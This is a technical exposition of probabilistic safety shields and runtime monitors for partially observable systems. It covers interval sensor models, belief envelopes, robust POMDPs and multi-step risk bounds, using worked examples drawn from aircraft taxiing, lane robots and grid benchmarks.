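Interval POMDP shielding, Scarbro and Mangal's method for dealing with limited data, replaces each sensor probability Z(o|s) with an interval and considers every sensor model that fits inside the intervals.

The designer collects n labelled images of state s and counts the number k for which the network outputs label o. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the Clopper–Pearson interval excludes any value for the probability of o in state s that would give a count of k or fewer, or a count of k or more, less than a 2.5 per cent chance.

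For a label that never appears in 50 images, the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is the value z at which 50 images without the label would have probability 0.025:

(1 − z)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so z = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071

The interval runs from 0 to 0.071, so the method still allows for an outcome that would have probability zero if estimated from the raw counts. Scarbro and Mangal chose Clopper–Pearson intervals over the narrower Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson coverage is at least the stated level for every sample size. Wilson coverage can fall below that level, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1.

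The guarantee holds only if all the intervals are right. By the union bound, the chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of their individual chances of missing. The aircraft benchmark has 16 states and 16 labels, so it has 256 intervals. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole table, the designer can allow each interval a miss probability of 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. This raises the upper limit for a label never seen in 50 images from 0.071 to 0.169, and getting back to 0.071 would take about 125 images of each state. If the designer built every interval at the 95 per cent level, up to 13 of the 256 could be expected to miss, and the union bound would give no guarantee for the whole table.

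Scarbro and Mangal point out that the union bound is conservative because the counts for one state all come from the same images. They mention that independent misses would allow narrower intervals, but the gain here is tiny, because the permitted miss probability would rise only from 0.000195 to 0.000200. They also suggest a joint confidence region for each row of the table, which could use the fact that the probabilities in a row add up to one.

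A new controller may take the aircraft to different positions, but it does not change how often the network mislabels a given position. The table therefore stays valid, unlike the coverage of a conformal set. This argument requires the label frequencies to be roughly the same throughout each state. A state in the aircraft benchmark spans a range of positions and headings, so a controller that keeps to one end of that range could change the state's label frequencies.

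New weather or a dirty lens changes the table itself. Scarbro and Mangal describe the intervals as some protection against this, but an interval's width depends on the number of images, not on how much conditions may change. Suppose rain raises a misread rate from almost zero to 0.02. If 50 clean images produced no misreads, the interval would extend to 0.071 and contain the new rate. With 5,000 clean images and still no misreads, it would extend only to 0.0007 and miss the new rate. Collecting more data in good weather thus removes the accidental protection. A designer who expects rain has to collect images in rain or deliberately widen the intervals.

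### An update with two states

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the method with a two-state system that never changes state. The sensor has two labels, o and ō, and the data give the following intervals.

| | Label o | Label ō |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| State 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The probabilities in each row of a sensor model must add up to 1, which narrows the intervals. In state 1, label ō has a probability between 0.10 and 0.30, so the probability of o must be between 0.70 and 0.90. In state 2, the same reasoning gives 0.20 to 0.40 for o.

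The agent's current belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and it now reads o. The new belief in state 1 is

b₁′ = b₁w₁ ÷ (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of o in the two states. This is lowest when b₁ and w₁ are as low as possible and w₂ is as high as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest value, 27/31, or about 0.871. If an action is admissible only in state 1, its admissibility average equals b₁′, so its worst score is 0.538.

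A shield that uses the midpoint of every range takes b₁ = 0.5, w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.3, which gives a score of 0.727. With β = 0.6, it allows the action, while the worst-case shield blocks it. Neither source of uncertainty is enough to block the action by itself. The worst score is 0.636 if only the sensor probabilities are uncertain, and 0.64 if only the earlier belief is.

If the agent reads o again, the lowest possible belief in state 1 rises to 0.67, and the worst-case shield stops blocking the action.

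### Enclosing the belief set

With two states, the belief set is an interval and the agent only has to track its ends, but with more states the set becomes a complicated shape. Moving the beliefs through the dynamics keeps the set convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Bayes' rule can make the set non-convex, because it multiplies each state's probability by an uncertain sensor probability and then divides by the total.

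The number of corners also grows quickly. Each sensor probability can be at either end of its interval, so a single belief over 16 states can lead to as many as 2¹⁶ = 65,536 extreme cases after one reading and over four billion after two. Many of these are redundant, but the agent would have to identify them.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose the belief set in a simpler shape, which they call an envelope. Their envelope is a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. The agent updates the box in four steps after every action and reading.

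1. It moves every belief b in the box through the dynamics. This gives each state s′ a predicted probability y(s′) = Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s), which is linear in b.
2. It multiplies y(s′) by the sensor probability w(s′). Since both are uncertain, the product is not linear, so the method replaces it by four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. For example, if y is between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.7 and 0.9, then at y = 0.5 and w = 0.8 the inequalities allow any product from 0.39 to 0.41. The true product is 0.40.
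3. It divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. A standard change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns this division into linear constraints without changing the result.
4. It finds the lowest and highest new probability of each state by linear programming, and these limits form the next box.

In the 16-state aircraft benchmark, the agent solves at least 32 linear programs after each reading, with roughly 64 to 80 variables per program. To judge an action, it solves one more linear program, which finds the lowest admissibility average in the box. The shield allows the action only if this minimum is at least β.

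The envelope contains every belief that fits the history and some that don't. Suppose there are four cells, and every belief in the exact set gives the two left-hand cells a total of 0.8. Each left-hand cell ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and each right-hand cell from 0 to 0.2. The envelope keeps these ranges but not the total, so it also contains the belief (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), whose left-hand total is 0.6. If an action is admissible only on the left, its worst-case score is 0.8 over the exact set but 0.6 over the envelope. Tracking the total as well would prevent this drop but require more linear programs per update.

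The method also lets the sensor model change within its intervals at every step, whereas an estimated table usually represents one fixed but unknown model. Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts at 50:50 and reads o, then ō. The lowest belief in state 1 is 0.273 with a fixed model and 0.179 with one that can change, because the probability of o in state 1 can then be 0.7 for one reading and 0.9 for the next. Allowing for change is safe whether or not the model is fixed, but it blocks more actions. Scarbro and Mangal chose this approach because they wanted the guarantee to hold for any permitted perception error at each step, and because it lets the agent update a compact envelope.

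### What the soundness theorem covers

Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true sensor model lies within the intervals, then after any history, every action the shield allows is admissible in the true state with probability at least β. They use induction to show that the envelope always contains every belief that fits the history. The first envelope contains the agent's initial belief, and each update encloses every result that Bayes' rule could give. The correct belief is therefore always inside the envelope, so its admissibility average is at least the minimum over the envelope.

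The theorem holds for each individual history, so it applies to an aircraft near the runway's edge as well as one on the centre line. But it requires a table with no bad intervals, which depends on the labelled data. With a confidence level of λ = 0.95, up to 5 per cent of datasets would yield a table with at least one bad interval, and the designer cannot tell whether their dataset is one of these. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities and the initial belief are correct, and that the real system has the model's finite set of states.

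The score is the probability that the action is admissible now, which can differ from the probability that the run will succeed. In the two-lane problem, waiting is admissible whichever lane is blocked, so it keeps its misleading score of 1 under any belief set. Taking the minimum over a belief set accounts for uncertain weights but does not correct the overstated per-state numbers. A designer can address both problems by replacing those numbers with Q_π(s,a) for an executable policy π and taking the same minimum, provided the Q_π values also account for the uncertain sensors.

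In Scarbro and Mangal's benchmarks, where admissible actions carry no one-step risk, the score does bound the probability of staying safe for the next step. They use this bound to derive a multi-step guarantee, which the next section examines.

Dependent readings can break the theorem's condition even if every interval contains the right long-run frequency. Suppose tests show that the path sensor reports "clear" with probability between 0.85 and 0.95 when the path is clear and between 0.10 and 0.30 when it is blocked. After three "clear" readings, the lowest belief that the path is clear is 0.85³ ÷ (0.85³ + 0.30³) = 0.958. If the second and third readings are copies of the first, the correct belief is still about 0.82, well below the supposed worst case. The condition fails because a copy of a "clear" reading is also "clear" with probability 1, which is outside both intervals.

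### What sampling gives up

Scarbro and Mangal also propose a shield that needs less computation because it replaces the envelope with a sample of beliefs. It keeps up to 500 beliefs and updates them with 100 randomly chosen sets of sensor probabilities at each step. It then takes the lowest admissibility average in the sample.

The lowest score in a sample of beliefs can be above the true minimum but never below it, so sampling may overestimate safety, and the soundness theorem does not apply. In the two-state example, only about 2.3 per cent of uniform random choices of b₁, w₁ and w₂ give a score below 0.6. A sample of 100 would include none of these choices about 10 per cent of the time, and the shield would then allow an action it should block. The problem is worse in larger models, because the worst belief may require many sensor probabilities to be near a particular end of their intervals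 at once.

The true minimum lies between the envelope's score and the sample's, so neither score can be off by more than the gap between them. On 200 runs of the aircraft benchmark, the mean gap per action was 0.048 when the sampled sensor models could change at every step, as the envelope assumes. Under that assumption, the envelope's score was therefore at most 0.048 too low on average. When each sample kept one sensor model throughout, the mean gap was 0.063. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the difference to the envelope's protection against a changing sensor, which a system with a stable sensor does not need.

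### Monitors that weigh risk

A runtime monitor estimates the current risk and raises an alarm if the risk is too high, but it does not choose or block actions. Junges and colleagues studied monitors for systems in which some choices have no known probabilities. In their example, an aircraft is about to land and a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The detector's errors have known probabilities, but the probability that the driver will cross is unknown.

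The designer assigns a risk r(s) to each state, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. For every way of settling the open choices, the readings lead to a belief. The monitor uses the highest belief-weighted risk:

R = max over beliefs b in the set of Σₛ b(s) r(s)

Suppose the vehicle starts beside the runway. If its driver tries to cross, the vehicle is on the runway by the next reading with probability 0.5. The detector reports "off the runway" with probability 0.9 when the vehicle is off the runway and 0.2 when it is on the runway. After such a report, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is 0 if the driver did not try to cross, and 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18 if he did. If landing leads to a crash half the time when the vehicle is on the runway and never otherwise, the monitor reports a risk of 0.09.

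If the model has no open choices, there is only one belief, and R is the average of r(s) weighted by that belief. If the model has only open choices and no probabilities, R is the highest risk in any possible state, which is the minimum rule stated in terms of risk. The formula therefore covers both approaches, as well as models that combine open choices with probabilities. It can also avoid the overstatement from full-information policies, because the model includes the controller, so the designer can compute r(s) for what that controller will do.

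Tracking all the beliefs is again impractical. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states whose belief sets have 2ⁿ corners, so 41 states can produce more than a million corners. They also prove that in some cases the monitor cannot safely drop any corner, even one with a low risk now, because later readings may make it the riskiest.

They avoid the problem by computing the highest risk without building the belief set. Their algorithm makes a copy of the model for each reading so far. Any simulated run that disagrees with a reading goes back to the start, so only runs that fit the whole history reach the end. A model checker then finds the choices that give the highest risk at the end. This takes polynomial time, although memory use grows with the number of readings.

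The same idea gives an exact test for the interval shield when the sensor model may change at every step. Instead of asking whether a belief-weighted average is at least β, one can subtract β from each state's verdict and ask whether the average of the results is at least zero. Dividing by a positive total does not change the sign, so the awkward division in Bayes' rule drops out. Start at the latest reading with g(s) = 1 − β if the action is admissible in s, and g(s) = −β if it is not. Then work back through the history, one reading at a time:

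g(s) ← Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) · min(w⁻(s′)g(s′), w⁺(s′)g(s′))

Here a is the action taken before the reading, and w⁻ and w⁺ are the lower and upper limits on the probability of that reading in s′. The worst sensor model uses the lower limit in states where g is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. The action passes if the average of g under the initial belief is at least zero.

In the two-state example with β = 0.6, g is initially 0.4 in state 1 and −0.6 in state 2. Multiplying by the sensor limits gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24. Since the initial belief in state 1 may be as low as 0.4, the lowest average is 0.4 × 0.28 − 0.6 × 0.24 = −0.032, and the shield blocks the action, as before.

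For 16 states and 20 readings, this sweep takes about 5,000 multiplications by transition probabilities per action, without the looseness of the box. Scarbro and Mangal argue that recomputing the exact shield from the whole history scales much worse than updating an envelope. That is a good reason to use the envelope for very long runs, but it looks weak for runs of 15 to 30 moves like those in their benchmarks.

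### Monitors learned from data

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of monitor to transition probabilities learned from simulated runs. Each probability gets an interval, and the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals, which still takes polynomial time to calculate. The learning method starts with very wide intervals and moves both ends towards the observed frequencies, so transitions from rarely visited states keep wide intervals for longer. The method then collects more data for histories where the lowest and highest possible risks are far apart.

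In a benchmark with two robots and 1,001 states, a monitor based on single estimates understated the risk for almost half of the histories, roughly as expected if its errors were equally likely to go either way. The interval monitor overstated the risk almost every time. Most of the understatements were small, but in a benchmark designed to include rarely visited regions, the single-estimate monitor sometimes classified high-risk histories as low-risk.

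The interval monitor is cautious only if its intervals contain the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to those probabilities as the amount of data goes to infinity, which is a weaker guarantee than a confidence level for a fixed number of samples. The monitor's caution also depends on its model having the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner in a snakes-and-ladders benchmark, the interval monitor understated the risk for a significant number of histories, though for fewer than the single-estimate monitor did.

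### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP uses a set of models to choose a whole policy, whereas an interval shield uses it to check one action at a time. If only the sensor model is uncertain, the best guaranteed chance of success is

max_π min_Z V_π(b; Z)

where V_π(b; Z) is the chance that executable policy π succeeds from the initial belief b if the sensor model is Z. Provided the true model is in the set, this value never exceeds the true safety probability. It avoids both errors because π must choose its actions from the history, and each model determines how the sensors will behave later as well as the current belief.

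Suppose the lane robot's detector identifies the blocked lane with an estimated probability of 0.97 while the robot waits, but tests show only that the true probability is between 0.93 and 0.99. A planner that uses the estimate waits, because 0.97 is higher than the 0.95 for looking, whereas a robust planner looks, because waiting guarantees only 0.93.

In *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020), Suilen, Jansen and colleagues cite imperfect knowledge of sensor accuracy as a reason to plan for the worst case over a set of models. Although the set is infinite, they turn the search for a policy into a convex optimisation problem with finitely many constraints, and they solve benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of states. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) instead seeks a finite-state controller with the lowest worst-case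 expected cost, by repeatedly selecting a pessimistic model and computing a controller for it. The method uses intervals only for transition probabilities, but it also covers uncertain sensors because a designer can include the sensor reading in the state.

The answer can depend on whether the unknown model stays fixed. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) describe a robust POMDP as a game between the agent and an opponent called nature, which chooses the model. In their drone example, a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, while the wind can change from one move to the next. For many robust MDPs, where the state is visible, the value is the same whether the model is fixed or can change. Bovy and colleagues prove that the two values can differ when the state is hidden.

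Suppose a two-lane detector is wired in one of two ways, so it is either always right or always wrong. If the wiring is fixed, the robot can test the detector on a known obstacle to learn which way it is wired, and then always choose the free lane. If the wiring can change at every reading, the test is useless, and the robot can guarantee only the 0.5 it gets by guessing. Bovy and colleagues also show that the value can depend on whether nature chooses before or after seeing the agent's latest action. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) applies the game approach to omega-regular objectives, a broad class of specifications that includes reaching a goal and avoiding bad states.

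These methods require the designer to supply the set of models. Kraske and colleagues instead start from a finished policy and a required value, and search for the largest deviation δ from the estimated sensor probabilities at which the policy's worst-case value still meets the requirement. Increasing δ can only lower the worst-case value, so their algorithm can halve the search range at each step. If the lane robot waits and then follows a detector with an estimated accuracy of 0.97, and the required success probability is 0.95, the largest allowed δ is 0.02.

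Kraske and colleagues also distinguish fixed sensor errors from ones that can depend on the history. If the policy is a finite-state controller, they prove that it is enough to consider errors that depend on the controller's current memory state instead of the whole history. The search then takes polynomial time, while the search for a fixed error may take exponential time. The faster calculation is more cautious because history-dependent errors include fixed ones, so its δ is also safe for a sensor with a fixed error.

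## From one decision to a whole run

A shield checks one action at a time, but its designer usually wants the whole run to be safe. If every action carries a separate 5 per cent risk of a crash, a robot has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 actions. A shield that allows this risk at each step would therefore allow runs that usually end in a crash.

### The interval shield's bound for H steps

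Scarbro and Mangal extend their one-step guarantee to a run of H steps. An allowed action is admissible with probability at least β. A second number, γ, is the least probability that the system remains in the safe set C when it takes an admissible action from a state in C. If the run starts in C and the true sensor model lies within the learned intervals, their theorem states that

Pr(the run stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

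In all four of their benchmarks γ is 1, so the bound is βᴴ.

| β | Bound for 20 steps | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.366 |
| 0.9995 | 0.990 | 0.951 |

A guarantee of 0.99 over 20 steps therefore needs a β of about 0.9995, which is hard to reach with limited data. Suppose driving on is admissible only if the path is clear, and a clear path is labelled "clear" with a probability of at least 0.95. If the label never appeared in 50 images of a blocked path, the upper limit on its probability for a blocked path is again 0.071. Starting from 50:50, the lowest belief that the path is clear is 0.930 after one "clear" reading, 0.994 after two and 0.9996 after three. The robot would need three such readings before the shield allowed it to drive on.

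### What the proof assumes about the past

Let Eₜ be the event that the run has stayed in C up to step t. By the chain rule, the probability of staying in C for H steps is the product of the factors Pr(Eₜ₊₁ | Eₜ). Scarbro and Mangal argue that each factor is at least βγ, because the allowed action is admissible with probability at least β and an admissible action then keeps the system in C with probability at least γ.

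However, the shield computes its score from the history alone, while each factor is also conditional on the run having been safe so far. This extra condition changes the belief and can lower the score.

Suppose an aircraft taxis past 20 points, and a bump at one of them briefly pushes a wheel over the edge line. The bump is equally likely to be at any of the points, and the camera detects neither the bump nor the crossing. Driving on also counts as admissible while the wheel is over the line, because it brings the aircraft back into its lane. At every point, driving on is admissible with probability 0.95, so a shield with β = 0.95 allows it. But every run crosses the line once, so the probability of staying in C for all 20 steps is 0, although the formula gives 0.358.

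The proof does work if failure is permanent and no action is admissible after it. An action can then be admissible only in states where the run has been safe so far, so removing the failed states from the belief and rescaling the rest can only raise the score. If crossing the line were a permanent failure, the 5 per cent chance that the aircraft had already failed would add to the 5 per cent chance of a bump at the next point. The score would fall to 0.90, and the shield would block the second move. Scarbro and Mangal's aircraft benchmark meets both conditions. Its failure state is absorbing, meaning the system never leaves it, so with γ = 1 no action is admissible there.

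Under this condition, the score already includes the risk of earlier failures. Suppose the shield still allows an action at the last step. Then, given the history up to that point, the probability that the run has been safe so far and survives the last step is at least βγ, however many steps came before.

The bound still needs the power of H, because a robot may notice a failure at once. In that case, while the robot is still moving, its belief gives no weight to past failures, so each step can add a new 5 per cent risk. Its chance of completing 20 steps can be as low as 0.358, which is exactly the bound.

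The theorem also assumes that the shield always leaves the agent an action, so it does not cover cases where the shield blocks every action and the agent cannot safely stop, as with an aircraft in flight.

### Multiplying averages

A product of one-step averages can be far too pessimistic when the same hidden fact causes the danger at every step. Suppose a bridge is sound with probability 0.9 and otherwise collapses the first time a robot crosses it. A robot that must cross ten times succeeds with probability 0.9, because a bridge that holds once will hold every time. Multiplying ten averages of 0.9 gives about 0.35, as if the robot faced a new bridge at each crossing.

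More generally, suppose the hidden state never changes and the robot survives each step with probability p(s) in state s. Its chance of surviving H steps is the average of the products, which is never smaller than the product of the averages:

Σₛ b(s) p(s)ᴴ ≥ (Σₛ b(s) p(s))ᴴ

The error is in the opposite direction in the example of the aircraft and its hidden bump. The product of the averages is 0.358, but the true probability is 0. The product is too high because each point that turns out to have no bump makes a bump at one of the remaining points more likely.

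The chain rule gives the exact answer in both cases if each factor uses a belief updated on survival. After one successful crossing, the bridge is certainly sound, so the factors are 0.9 followed by nine 1s. For the aircraft, the factors are 19/20, 18/19, 17/18 and so on, down to 0.

Now suppose a weak bridge collapses at only half of all crossings. The first crossing succeeds with probability 0.95. If it does, the belief that the bridge is sound rises to 0.9/0.95 = 0.947, and the second crossing succeeds with probability 0.974. The probability that both succeed is the product, 0.925, which matches the direct calculation of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5². The true probability that ten crossings all succeed is just over 0.90, while multiplying ten averages of 0.95 gives 0.60.

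### Execution risk

A chance-constrained POMDP limits the probability that the agent ever enters a bad state. Planning under such a limit requires the *execution risk*, which is the probability that a policy enters a bad state now or later. Let r(b) be the total belief in bad states. Remove those states from b and rescale the rest to get the survivors' belief b̂. If the policy now takes action a, its execution risk is

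er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σₒ Pr(o | b̂, a) er(b′)

where b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives when it starts from b̂. When no moves remain, er(b) = r(b). The calculation is valid even if the agent would not notice a failure, since nothing it does afterwards can make that run safe.

For two crossings of the weak bridge, the belief after the first crossing assigns probability 0.05 to a collapse. Runs that survive the first crossing have a 0.026 risk at the second, so the execution risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.026 = 0.075, or 1 − 0.925.

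The recursion also determines how much more risk an agent can take. If the limit for the whole run is Δ and the risk at the current step is r, the later risk for an agent that survives this step, averaged over observations, can be at most (Δ − r)/(1 − r). With Δ = 0.05 and r = 0.03, this limit is about 0.021.

State-level estimates can speed up the search for a policy. Since the average of P* is never below the true safety probability, the average of 1 − P*(s) never exceeds the execution risk of any executable policy. Likewise, 1 minus an action's QMDP score never exceeds the execution risk of any executable policy that starts with that action. These estimates are *optimistic heuristics*, which means they may underestimate the risk but never overestimate it. A planner can discard an action whose estimate exceeds the risk limit, but has to search further if the estimate is within the limit.

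In the two-lane problem, for example, suppose a missed deadline counts as a failure and the risk limit is 0.04. The estimated risks are 0.50 for passing on either side, 0.05 for looking and 0 for waiting, so the planner discards every move except waiting. After the wait, the lowest estimate for any move is 0.50, so waiting also exceeds the limit, and the planner finds that no policy meets it. With a limit of 0.10, the planner would keep the option of looking and find that it meets the limit. In this example, the optimistic estimate for waiting only adds some extra search.

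An average over future observations can also hide a high risk after one of them. Suppose a plan has a total risk of 0.05, all of it after a reading that occurs 10 per cent of the time. The plan meets a limit of 0.05 when the robot sets out, but if the reading occurs, the remaining plan has a risk of 0.50. If the robot then plans again under the same limit, it will reject the action it had planned.

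*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) criticises planners that enforce an averaged constraint only at the start of the search. The future such a planner considers differs from what the robot will do, because the robot will enforce the constraint again when it replans. The paper's planner instead constrains the beliefs inside the search tree. It prunes actions that violate these constraints and removes those actions' contributions from the values it has already computed, so that unsafe continuations don't inflate the value of earlier actions.

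### Safe at each moment or throughout

A limit on the risk at each moment does not by itself limit the risk over the whole run. Suppose a robot is in an unsafe area with probability 0.05 at each of 20 moments. If the same 5 per cent of runs are unsafe every time, the other 95 per cent are safe throughout. If a different 5 per cent are unsafe each time, as with the aircraft and the bump, no run is safe throughout.

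A designer who has only moment-by-moment limits can add them up. Keeping the total risk below 0.05 over 20 moments requires a limit of 0.0025 at each one. This method fails in continuous time because there are infinitely many moments to add.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) describes this limitation in earlier safety filters for beliefs. These filters use *control barrier functions*, which restrict a robot's commands so that it cannot leave a chosen set. If the robot knows its state, the set can consist of safe positions, and a suitable barrier function keeps the robot safe at all times. If the state is hidden, the set must consist of acceptable beliefs instead. Even if the belief never leaves that set, each belief in it may carry some risk, so the guarantee applies to one moment at a time.

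Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction to extend the guarantee to a finite horizon. The conformal result they start from needs at least (1 − δ)/δ samples for a failure rate of δ, or 19 samples for 5 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent. If each sample is a whole run, scored by its worst moment, this minimum does not grow with the length of the run. The guarantee then depends on the real run coming from the same distribution as the samples. Their filter solves only a small optimisation problem for each command and works in real time with beliefs of more than 10,000 dimensions. They tested the system on a robot that finds its position by bumping into walls.

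If failure is permanent and the belief includes runs that have already failed, the probability of being safe at the last moment equals the probability of having been safe throughout, because a run that failed early is still in a failed state at the end.

### Risk already taken

Risk can add up in the same way when the agent sees the state perfectly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three moves. On each of the first two, the agent can take either a safe step or a risky one that fails with probability 0.10. The third move fails with probability 0.10 whatever the agent does.

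Suppose the limit for the whole run is 0.20 and a shield tests each action by adding its risk to the lowest possible risk afterwards. A risky first step passes, because the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. If the agent survives and proposes a risky second step, the calculation from its new state gives 0.19 again, so the shield allows that step too. An agent that takes both steps fails with probability 0.271. The shield is *memoryless*, meaning its decision depends only on the current state, so the risk of the first step no longer counts once the agent has survived it.

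Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept this weakness to keep the computation manageable. Their shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next h steps below a limit. They acknowledge that a run may still reach a state where no action meets the limit. There, the shield allows the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe, so the agent always has an allowed action but may exceed the limit.

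Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure for shields with an absolute cut-off and a visible state. If every allowed action has a risk of at most λ under the best possible continuation, and the agent never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n′ steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′. For the three moves above, with λ = 0.20, the bound is 0.488. They point out that no such guarantee exists for a shield that compares each action with the safest one available, because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

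Their bound does not depend on how many steps ahead the shield looks. Suppose an agent can either stand still safely or take a gamble that fails with probability λ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. However far ahead the shield looks, gambling once and then standing still has a risk of λ, so the shield allows the gamble every time. The test checks that a safe continuation exists, but the agent does not have to follow it.

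Heck and colleagues solve this by keeping a running total. Their *optimistic shield* adds up the incurred risk along the path so far:

Σₜ Pr(path up to step t) · (P*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ))

The term in brackets is the loss from an earlier section, which is how much more dangerous the chosen action is than the safest one. The shield allows an action if it keeps the total at or below the limit minus the unavoidable risk. In the example, this difference is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. A risky first step uses 0.09 of it. A risky second step would add 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it and the agent's overall risk stays at 0.19.

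Their *pessimistic shield* first calculates the risk if the agent always takes the most dangerous action, which is 0.271. This is 0.071 too high, so the shield replaces a risky first step with a safe one. That lowers the worst possible risk to 0.19, and the shield then allows a risky second step.

The two shields differ more when chance can send the agent down different paths. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.50. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit. In either room, the optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted safely in the other, so it gets 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 and allows the fatal action. The agent can therefore take the fatal action in whichever room it enters, and so always fail. The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have taken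 the fatal action in the other room, and blocks the fatal action in both.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can both enforce such a limit on every agent and leave every safe policy unchanged. The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged but does not always enforce the limit, while the pessimistic shield always enforces it but blocks some safe policies. In their tests, the pessimistic shield allowed no more than a classical shield that permits only the safest actions.

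A designer can take a middle course by deciding before the run to allow the fatal action in the first room but not in the second. A shield of this kind is *saturated* if allowing any further policy would break the limit. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from recorded runs and check the total risk after every addition. They also prove that updating the shield at every step of a run can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the shield is safe. In the coin-toss example, a shield updated during the run would allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered.

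These shields assume that the state is visible. Applying their formula to P* and Q* when the state is hidden would bring back the overstatement. In the two-lane problem, the total would stay at zero until the robot had to guess. A shield that used values calculated for beliefs would detect the problem in time. V* is 0.95 at the start and 0.50 after an uninformative wait, so the shield would count a risk of 0.45 for waiting.

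### The safety of a whole manoeuvre

Another way to account for later steps is to judge a whole manoeuvre before the agent begins it. In reinforcement learning, a manoeuvre such as "drive to the next intersection" is called an *option*. It consists of a fixed way of choosing actions and a rule for when to stop.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield from single actions to options. They write p(s,a) for the probability that one action is safe, as the logic program computes it, and define the safety of option o as the expected product of these values:

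P(s,o) = E[p(s₀,a₀) · p(s₁,a₁) · … ]

The product runs until the option ends, and the expectation covers every path the option might take from s. Averaging these products avoids the error of multiplying averages over different possible paths.

The agent can learn this number without a model of the environment. Let e(s′) be the probability that the option ends on reaching s′. Then

P(s,o) = E[p(s,a) · (e(s′) + (1 − e(s′)) · P(s′,o))]

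After each observed step, the learning algorithm moves its estimate of P(s,o) towards the value inside the expectation, using its current estimate of P(s′,o). Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, the equation has a unique solution, and applying the exact update N times reaches it from any starting guess. The solution does not depend on how the agent chooses between options, so a designer can learn it from data collected beforehand.

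The product equals the probability that every step is safe only if the safety of each step is independent of the others, given the states and actions. Persistent sensor errors can violate this assumption. Suppose a network examines ten images of the same lane and each time gives a probability of 0.9 that the lane is clear. If driving is safe exactly when the lane is clear, the option is safe with probability 0.9, but the product is again 0.35. Including the lane's condition in the state would restore independence, but the agent would then have to know that condition to look up the option's safety.

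Their experiments do not test this problem, because they assume correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The agent moves through a grid city and observes its exact coordinates and whether it is school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. On the larger map, an agent that learned option safety during training committed 87 per cent fewer safety violations than an unshielded agent that used the same options. An agent that learned option safety beforehand committed almost none.

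An option's score also covers only what happens before the option ends. An option still scores 1 if it safely takes the agent to a place where every further option is dangerous. Over several options, the agent can therefore face the lane robot's problem again, with each choice looking safe until no safe choice remains.

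## What experiments found when averages and conservative rules were compared

Scarbro and Mangal tested two averages and three rules that were more cautious, all with the same controllers. The cautious rules usually led to fewer crashes but more often left the agent with no allowed action. With thresholds chosen to finish as many runs as possible, an average did best on three of the four benchmarks.

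### Four benchmarks and five shields

| Benchmark | Task | States | Observations | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | Cross a grid without entering an obstacle cell | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without a collision or an empty tank | 344 | 29 | 30 |

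Scarbro and Mangal based the sensor model for TaxiNet on the recorded mistakes of an image network, and the one for CartPole on a network they trained themselves. For the two grid tasks, they wrote a sensor model by hand and added noise. They also removed the Refuel readings that would reveal a crash or an empty tank, because a trained controller could solve the original task almost perfectly, which left a shield little to improve.

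The *single-belief* shield averages the states' safety probabilities over one Bayesian belief, and the *observation* shield averages them over a belief computed from the current reading alone. The *belief-set* shield uses the lowest average across an envelope of beliefs, and the *sampled* shield uses the lowest average across a sample of them. The *support-based* shield does not use probabilities and requires certainty.

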